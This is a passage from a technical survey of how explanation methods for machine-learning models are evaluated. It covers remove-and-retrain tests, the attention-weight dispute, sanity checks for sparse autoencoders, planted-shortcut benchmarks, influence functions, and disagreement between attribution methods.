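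Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than randomly chosen pixels at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which needed 15 times as many maps, also did worse than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random on all three collections. One squares the gradients before averaging them over the noisy copies, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues had no explanation for the improvement, but noticed that both variants tended to erase whole objects, while the other methods erased scattered pixels.

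That observation points to a weakness in the test. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but it cannot fill in a missing object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Removing up to 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest did not lower accuracy, whereas Grad-CAM did very well on the test. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps made the two about equal.

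*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that remove-and-retrain and a later removal test, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry maps. It analyses the problem through the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Smoothing a map requires no further access to the network, so it cannot add information about the network. It can make existing information easier to use by suppressing noise, so a better score after smoothing is not always an error. But when scores rise with blur, users cannot tell from a score whether a method is more faithful or only produces less scattered maps.

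The results below random are also suspect. A random choice uses no information about the network, so a method has to be misleading to do worse, unless something else helps the retrained network. The erased pixels may trace the outline of the object, and a network can learn to recognise a bird from the shape of the erased area.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose Ana's bank records both annual and monthly income, and its model uses only the annual figure. If a tester deletes that column and retrains, the new model will use monthly income and predict just as well. The test would rate annual income as unimportant, although the original model depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, so they erase pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop.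 Remove-and-retrain therefore measures which pixels a network of that design needs, and plain deletion measures how one particular network reacts to strange images, so neither quite measures which pixels the original network used.

| Method | When weights or labels are random | Remove-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | worse than random |
| SmoothGrad | map changes | worse than random |
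| Integrated Gradients | signs change, outlines stay | worse than random |
| Guided backpropagation | map changes little | worse than random |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | among the best, on CIFAR-10 |

Grad-CAM is the only method in the table with good results in both columns. But it always produces smooth, blob-like heatmaps, so the blur bias may explain part of its good result in the second column.

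### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to an average inside a text network, went through a similar dispute. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks with attention on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions, then scrambled the attention weights instead of the whole network. Shuffling the weights among the words of a text often changed the prediction very little. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and usually found some. The original weights often agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word.

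Different weights can easily produce the same average in a recurrent network, because its internal vector for a word already contains information about the neighbouring words. If "was" and "terrible" both have an internal value of 0.9, the average is 0.9 whether their weights are 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.9 and 0.1. But the two sets of weights would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about which word mattered.

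Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had fitted the alternative weights to each text separately, after training, and that nobody had trained a network to produce them. On some of the data sets, giving every word the same weight worked nearly as well as learned attention, so scrambling the weights there could hardly have made a difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention, which was harder than fitting weights to each text. They also transferred the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The original weights helped that model more than the adversarial ones did, so they contained information about the words.

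The reply weakens the claim that attention explains nothing. Finding a second set of weights does not prove the first unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. But neither paper shows that a word's weight equals its share in the prediction, and the averaging example shows why it need not. Anyone using attention weights as an explanation should first check that the network does worse without them, then compare the weights with the effect of deleting words.

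### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders, now a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger one as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something people can understand, such as legal terminology. Because there are too many features to inspect by hand, a language model describes each one from the texts that activate it. An automatic score then measures how well a language model, given another prompt, can use the description to pick out the activating words.

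Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed these scores for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies with random weights. The larger trained models and their random copies had similar scores, but in the smallest models the random copies scored lower. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

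The descriptions of the random networks may be accurate. A feature that responds only to one particular word is easy to describe, and a random network preserves enough of its input to have such features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features, but not in random ones. A high score therefore shows only that people can describe a feature, which the network may not have learned.

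*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model trained and randomises parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline freezes the directions that represent the features at random values, and another does the same to the patterns that activate them. A third trains the directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

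These baselines are less random than the networks in Heap and colleagues' control, since the rest of each autoencoder still learns. The third has more freedom to learn than the other two, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point. But the two versions with fully fixed parts also remained competitive, so Korznikov and colleagues are right that good scores on these benchmarks do not validate the features.

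At least one measure does separate trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tabulates how fast each output feature of a computation changes with each input feature. If the features match the way the network computes, most entries should be close to zero. The tables were always much sparser for trained language models than for copies with random weights. This held even for ordinary sparse autoencoders, which suggests that they capture some learned structure that the description scores miss.

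## Tests where the right answer is known

If a heatmap of a chest X-ray highlights a corner of the picture instead of the lungs, either the network uses something in the corner or the heatmap is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 papers on evaluating explanations and noted that people who see an unexpected explanation cannot confidently tell these two cases apart. Researchers who build the data or the model themselves know which features the model uses, so they can check whether the explanation finds them.

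### LIME's recovery test

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that anyone can read off which words they use. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to ten words for any one review. LIME, which also listed ten words per review, recovered on average more than 90% of the words the model used, for both types of model. A procedure that removed one word at a time did about as well as Baehrens and colleagues' gradients on logistic regression but much worse on trees, because changing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

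Models like these make LIME look good. A logistic regression adds up weighted words before converting the total to a probability, and LIME also fits a sum of weighted words. LIME's list had room for every word the model could have used. The score also didn't penalize irrelevant words, so if a tree used four words of a review, a list of those four and six others would score 100%. The test shows that LIME can find the features of a small model, but not how well it works when hundreds of features interact.

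In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained random forests on reviews with ten artificial features added. Each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the final test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes, so they did not help distinguish the classes. The team selected pairs of forests that looked equally accurate before this final test but differed by at least 5% in it. A program simulating a user then marked every artificial feature in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest that depended on these features less. It picked the better forest more often with LIME than with one-at-a-time removal. However, the program knew in advance which features were artificial, and real users rarely have such a list.

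### Four planted bugs

A shortcut, or spurious signal, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, a hospital's tag on an X-ray can be a shortcut if that hospital treats the sickest patients. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) distinguish between bugs in the training data, such as shortcuts and wrong labels, bugs in the model's weights, and unsuitable inputs at the time of use. They tested 15 attribution methods on four planted bugs.

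To create the shortcut, they pasted every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could then tell empty sky from empty bamboo with 97% accuracy. They used SSIM, a similarity measure on which identical images score 1, to compare each method's maps with an ideal map that marked the whole background and nothing else. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although these were the SmoothGrad variants that did best when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second standard, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene. This standard is lenient because it compares each method partly with itself.

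The methods did not help find mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same image from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with a wrong label. The maps looked alike, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. The maps may be faithful, though, since a network that has memorised a dog as a "bird" may still use the dog's head to recognise the picture.

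Scrambling the weights gave the same result as in the earlier randomization tests: guided backpropagation and related methods were insensitive to the top layers. The test of unsuitable inputs used pictures of clothing, fed to a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between their pixels was only 0.001. A person comparing the maps by eye would have missed how little their pixel rankings agreed.

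The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend it. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that used a shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. Participants rejected the other faulty networks more firmly, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, not because of the maps.

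### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a trained model could reach high accuracy on the bird and dog data from the animals alone, the backgrounds alone or both together. A network that can classify empty backgrounds may therefore still use the animals, so treating a map that marks only the background as the right answer may be a mistake.

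Their remedy is to make the original content of the images less useful. Each image in a two-class problem keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. Without the planted feature, no model can then be expected to score above

max(r, 1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the labels are random and this limit is 50%. The researchers then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with one of the two labels. A network that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the artefact. The correct map has to cover the artefact's usual position even in images without it, because a network may use its absence to choose the second label.

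Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with a watermark, blur, pixel noise or a change of brightness or hue as the artefact. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five explanation methods tested on these networks (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed nearly all its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would have placed about 40%. The methods usually found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, which developers are least likely to need help finding.

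The same procedure works on text, and the results add to the dispute over attention weights. Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The networks classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so they must have used the articles. Yet over 11 training runs the articles received on average 10.3% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. A recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words, so attention to a word next to an article may not be a mistake. Even so, a reader could not have told from the weights that the articles decided the label.

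Rationale models, which select some of the words and pass only those to a classifier, did much better at finding the articles. They were less reliable when the articles in half of each review were unrelated to the label. Some of the models then selected those articles too, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that they mattered.

### Confirming a shortcut and discovering one

Developers mostly want help with shortcuts they have not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested known and unknown shortcuts separately. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

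To verify that a network used the shortcut, they added the shortcut to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as using it if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the shortcut's class. The comparison networks switched in less than 10% of cases for every planted signal. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps of tagged images and a map that marks only the tag.

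| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Someone who already suspects the tag can test for it better by adding it to clean images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish the right answer, and it requires no explanation method.

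An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag will probably inspect ordinary X-rays, which have no tag for a map to highlight. The researchers took untagged hand X-rays and compared the maps from networks that used the tag with the maps from networks that didn't. The SSIM was 0.35 to 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the first three methods did produce different maps. But an engineer with only one network can't make this comparison, and nothing in the difference suggests that a tag is the cause. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no attribution method reliably revealed it even when the researchers knew it was there.

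Concept activation vectors did better on visible shortcuts. They detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied these as concepts, but they missed the blur. They also produced fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores did not distinguish the two kinds of network.

Another 200 people rated networks after seeing SmoothGrad output, concept scores, a list of influential training examples or no explanation. About half knew in advance that there might be a shortcut. Among those who did not, the median rating of the faulty networks was 3 out of 5 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, so explanations lowered the ratings but did not lead people to reject the networks. Among those who were warned, only the group with concept scores rejected the faulty networks, with a median rating of 2.

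Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to see. For each of three planted artefacts, they used simple drawings of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network used the artefact, and tested it on explanations from other networks. Guessing would be right half the time, while the classifier was right in 72% to 83% of cases from heatmaps, 80% to 89% from influential training examples and 71% to 74% from concepts. When the artefact was a stripe, the classifier was right in 90% of cases from heatmaps of images that belonged to the stripe's class but had no stripe.

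They also questioned the similarity scores. In their trial, the measure for known shortcuts gave 1.000 to perfect heatmaps and 0.965 to pure noise. Their classifier did no better than chance on noise.

These results show that the information is often present in the explanations, but not that a developer could use it. Nobody named the shortcut for the classifier, but it learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. A hospital with one suspect network and no idea what is wrong with it has no such training set.

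### Models with hand-set weights

Relabelling guarantees that a network uses the planted region, but not that it uses all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge, so a test that counted the central objects as relevant would have given a lower score to a map that correctly ignored them.

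They therefore set a network's weights by hand. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and it reports which of several colours covers the most pixels. To detect a colour, three small circuits each output 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches, and a further unit computes

ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2)

The result is 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. The rest of the network counts the pixels of each colour. Every coloured pixel therefore matters equally, for its own colour and against the others, and the background has no effect.

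Whether several methods passed depended on small choices by the user. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255, but failed with a black baseline, which let background pixels receive credit. LIME passed when a recent segmentation network divided the image into patches but failed when one standard algorithm did. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong, even for neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Grad-CAM passed at locating positive evidence, but its maps are so coarse that they were judged against a smoothed version of the right answer.

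Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check removal tests. They built a version that behaves erratically when an image contains a colour outside its design, as a trained network may with greyed-out photographs. For a test that inserts pixels step by step, the correlation between its ranking of methods and the ranking by the known answer fell from 0.42 in the well-behaved version to 0.02 in the erratic one. For a test that deletes pixels, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This supports the objection that removal without retraining partly measures how a network reacts to strange images.

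### How benchmarks rank the methods

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, returned to trained models but measured directly what each one used. Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The training data include birds with missing parts, so removing a wing does not create an unfamiliar picture. The time series record the distance from the bird's centre to its outline as the outline is traced. The test on tables uses three numerical features and lowers one of them by a hundredth of its range.

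The table gives the overlap between each method's scores and the measured importance, where 1 is perfect. For images, it also shows how well the scores separate important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. The RISE method hides random parts of the input many times and averages the results.

| Method | Images, overlap | Images, separation | Time series, overlap | Tables, overlap |
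|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not tested |

LIME ranks last on images by one measure and first by the other. It works with whole patches of the image, so it easily separates the bird from the background but does not find which part of the bird mattered. Kernel SHAP's very poor results on time series may be due to its settings, which treated each of up to 1,251 time points as an independent feature.

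The gradient's near-perfect score on tables follows almost directly from how the benchmark defines the right answer. It lowers a feature by a hundredth of its range and records the change in output, which estimates the gradient. Integrated Gradients and SHAP score lower because they measure something else, comparing the input with a distant baseline. The image benchmark has a similar bias because it removes one part at a time. For the function 2a + 4ab at (1, 1), its right answer would be 6 for a and 4 for b, and it would count the Shapley values of 4 and 2 as errors. The right answer depends on how importance is defined, so this ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a method when a user needs a different definition.

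The rankings in other benchmarks differ too. SHAP did best at finding Zhou and colleagues' artefacts, while Integrated Gradients failed in AttributionLab but passed when its baseline was made slightly lighter. These tests are better at exposing faulty methods and settings than at identifying the best method. There is little reason to trust a method on a hard task if it fails a simple one, but a method that passes the simple task may still fail the hard one. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers first try their chosen explanation method on models trained so that they are certain to use a known feature. For example, if the method misses a watermark planted in a hospital's own X-rays, the hospital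 has no reason to trust it to find subtler features.

### Influence functions and retraining

For explanations by training example, retraining without the example gives the right answer, but doing this for every example is too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. If a model has n training examples, removing example z changes its loss on a test case t by approximately

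(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's weights, which measures how strongly z affects the weights during training. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The final factor, ∇L(t), converts the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on t. A positive result means that z was helping the model on t.

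Suppose a model's only weight is the average of its training examples, 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the weight is 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1. The estimated shift from removing that example is −3/4, but the average actually falls by 1, to 2. The estimate is off because it relies on removal being a tiny change, which is a poor assumption with four examples but a good one with thousands.

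The formula also assumes that the weights minimise the training loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Logistic regression meets these conditions. Koh and Liang chose a handwritten digit that such a model had misclassified, removed each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence in turn, and retrained the model each time. The estimates closely matched the actual changes. Koh and Liang also reported useful estimates for a small convolutional network, although its loss is not bowl-shaped.

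Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, for which they could compute H exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. They attribute this partly to the loss curving more sharply in deeper networks, which makes an estimate based on tiny changes less accurate. On ImageNet, even retraining gave noisy results. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined how the estimates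 are validated.

Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had been wrong to compare influence functions with retraining without one example, because a retrained deep network may settle on quite different weights for reasons unrelated to that example. They showed that influence functions come much closer to the result of adjusting the trained weights to reduce the example's effect, with penalties for changing the network's other predictions or moving the weights far. Estimating the effect of this adjustment can still help to find mislabelled or unusually important examples. But it does not tell a user what the model would have predicted had it never been trained on the example, which is the question Koh and Liang had posed.

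*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied the method to text classifiers. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation of H that took less computation. In smaller models, the most influential training passages often just shared words with the text being explained, while in larger models they were more often related in meaning. The influence of a passage nearly vanished when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases. Retraining such a model with one passage removed would take about as much computation as the original training, so they checked their approximation on much smaller networks, using Bae and colleagues' quantity as the right answer.

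## Whether explanations are stable and agree with each other

A developer with an ordinary model has no known correct explanations to check against, but can still compare one explanation with another. Researchers have made four such comparisons, each changing one thing. The table applies them to Ana's loan application and shows when a sound method should return matching results.

| What changes | Example | Should the explanations match? |
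|---|---|---|
| only the random sample | the bank runs LIME twice on her application | yes |
| the input, slightly | her income is £10 higher | only if the model treats both inputs alike |
| the method | the bank runs LIME, then Integrated Gradients | only if both methods compute the same quantity |
| the model | the bank retrains and gets the same accuracy | only if both models compute the same function |

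If a method gives different explanations in two runs on the same input, the difference is always a fault in the method, but a difference may be correct if the input, method or model has changed.

### Two runs on the same input

LIME works from a random sample of altered inputs, so a second run may pick out different features. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region and recorded the top three features each time.

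LIME selected different features in different runs. In several regions, it also tended to select the features that divided the data into regions rather than those that determined the label there. By default, it drew samples about as widely as the training data were spread, which is too wide for a local explanation. In one region, sampling over a tenth of that distance identified the correct three features. Drawing more samples makes repeated runs agree, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen sampling distance.

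LIME was much more stable on a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. Over 50 runs, it consistently chose the same five features, including race and age. Zhang and colleagues considered these explanations trustworthy partly because they were consistent, but a method that made the same mistake every time would be just as consistent.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how quickly the variation between repeated explanations shrinks with more samples. They explained each case ten times and calculated the average distance between the results. On data about dried beans, raising LIME's sample from 25 altered inputs to 125 cut the distance by two thirds. On tumour data with 30 features, the distance for Kernel SHAP was about 83,000 with 25 samples,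 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. The distance with 25 samples is probably so large because a regression cannot determine 30 weights from 25 rows. Yet 25 was the default for Kernel SHAP in Captum, a widely used library from Meta.

A setting that works for one model may also fail for another. Integrated Gradients approximates an integral in steps, without random sampling. Müller and colleagues trained 20 news classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. By their criterion, 25 steps were enough for one classifier, while two others needed 300.

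Random sampling can produce different explanations of the same prediction. Exact algorithms such as TreeSHAP avoid this because they don't sample. Kernel SHAP also avoids it when there are few enough features to run every combination (seven features have 128). Otherwise, a user can run the method twice and increase the sample size until the results agree.

### Nearly identical inputs

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They measure instability at an input x by

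L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of attributions and the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. If moving the input by 0.01 moves the attributions by 0.05, the ratio is 5.

Researchers tested LIME, SHAP and five other methods by searching for small changes to an input that would alter its explanation the most. In one case, a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's probability for the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different. On handwritten digits, all the methods were unstable, and LIME was the worst. Even random noise that barely affected the network's confidence sometimes changed LIME's explanation greatly.

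Sampling variance may account for part of LIME's poor result. If two runs on the same input give explanations that differ by 0.05, then for two inputs 0.01 apart, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input can reach 5 even when the model behaves identically on both. A search for the worst case will tend to find these chance differences unless every run uses the same random sample.

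The gradient's instability can't be explained this way, but it may not be a flaw. On the rippled line x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), the slope drops from 11 at x = 0 to −9 at x = 0.000314, though the output barely changes, so a faithful account of the slope has to change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves say that an explanation's purpose determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. An engineer debugging the model may want to see every quirk, whereas someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist from one input to the next.

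SmoothGrad suits the second purpose. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, it returns a slope of 1 at both points in the example. Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit on how fast explanations from SmoothGrad and the related variant of LIME can change. The limit is looser for steeper models and tighter for wider noise, and it doesn't depend on the number of features. But wider noise can average away a real effect, so a user cannot simply choose the most stable setting.

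Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists stability, which means giving the same explanations for similar examples, among the usual criteria for automatic evaluation. This is too strict as a general requirement, because it penalises a method for revealing that the model itself is erratic. If Ana and a neighbour with an almost identical application receive different reasons, the bank should first run the model on applications that fall between theirs to check whether the model is erratic there.

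### Different methods on one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the scores could not be compared, because LIME returns regression weights and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

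The team based six measures on these habits. Suppose one method ranks Ana's top features as debts (negative), time in job (negative) and income (positive), while another ranks them as time in job (negative), debts (negative) and income (negative).

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features on both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | features on both lists with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
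| Rank agreement | features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | features with the same sign and position | 0 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | the two orders as a whole, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tabular data, news texts and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Sampling variance did not cause the disagreement, because they used enough samples for the results to stabilize. Feature agreement, the overlap between two methods' top five features, was higher, but that means little because any two lists of five drawn from the same seven features share at least three.

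Disagreement was worse on texts, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, it depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same image patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason why explanation methods disagree. They show that eight methods all fit a linear model to the original model, but over different sets of inputs. The gradient and SmoothGrad use copies of the input with a little noise added to each feature. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input use copies scaled down as a whole towards zero. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, which hides one feature at a time, switch features on and off.

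A linear explanation that fits a model well near one input can be far off elsewhere. For example, the line y = 0 fits x² almost perfectly near x = 0 but is off by 4 at x = 2. Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If even the best linear model is off by d at its worst input, then any linear explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. The best explanation is therefore undefined until the user chooses a neighbourhood.

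Methods can disagree even about a linear model. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, such a model forecasts capital from two investments. The gradient ranks the investments by the effect of the next dollar put into each, while gradient × input ranks them by their share of the total, and the two rankings are opposite. This fits the results on the COMPAS data, where the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

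The choice of test can also determine which method does best. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, altering these should hardly change the prediction. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when they set the features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise instead.

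For continuous data, they recommend methods that recover a linear model's weights, such as the gradient. This is good advice for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change, but not for someone who wants to divide the model's output among its inputs. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit their framework. When guided backpropagation disagrees with the gradient, it is probably because guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image.

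Two methods that compare the input with the same baseline can still differ in how they divide an interaction's effect among features. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to this and to how methods fill in missing features, which also distinguishes marginal from conditional Shapley values. It looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead adds agreement between explanation methods as an adjustable training goal. This could reduce confusion for users, but it produces a different model, and methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

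Practitioners have mostly resolved disagreements between explanations by what they know of the methods or by intuition. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and almost another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition defeats the purpose of using explanations to check a model, because an explanation that reveals an unexpected fault is the most likely to look wrong.

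Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. It is better to first decide whether the question is about making a small change, removing a feature or comparing with a baseline, and then use a method suited to that question. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that would require researchers to state such choices alongside their results.

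### Equally accurate models

Many different models can fit the same data equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets, changing only the random starting weights, and kept those within five percentage points of the best accuracy. The networks' output probabilities were nearly indistinguishable, but the features ranked as most important for a case often differed substantially between networks that gave it the same label.

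In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated 81 data sets and took the ten best models for each, all within 3% of one another in accuracy. They then ranked each model's features by average SHAP value. On average, a feature's best and worst ranks were about a tenth of the list apart, or two places out of 20. In one extreme case, a feature came first for one model and 11th out of 20 for another.

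In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied either the starting weights, the order of the training data or dropout, which switches off random units during training. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced agreement about the top features the most. On images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed less.

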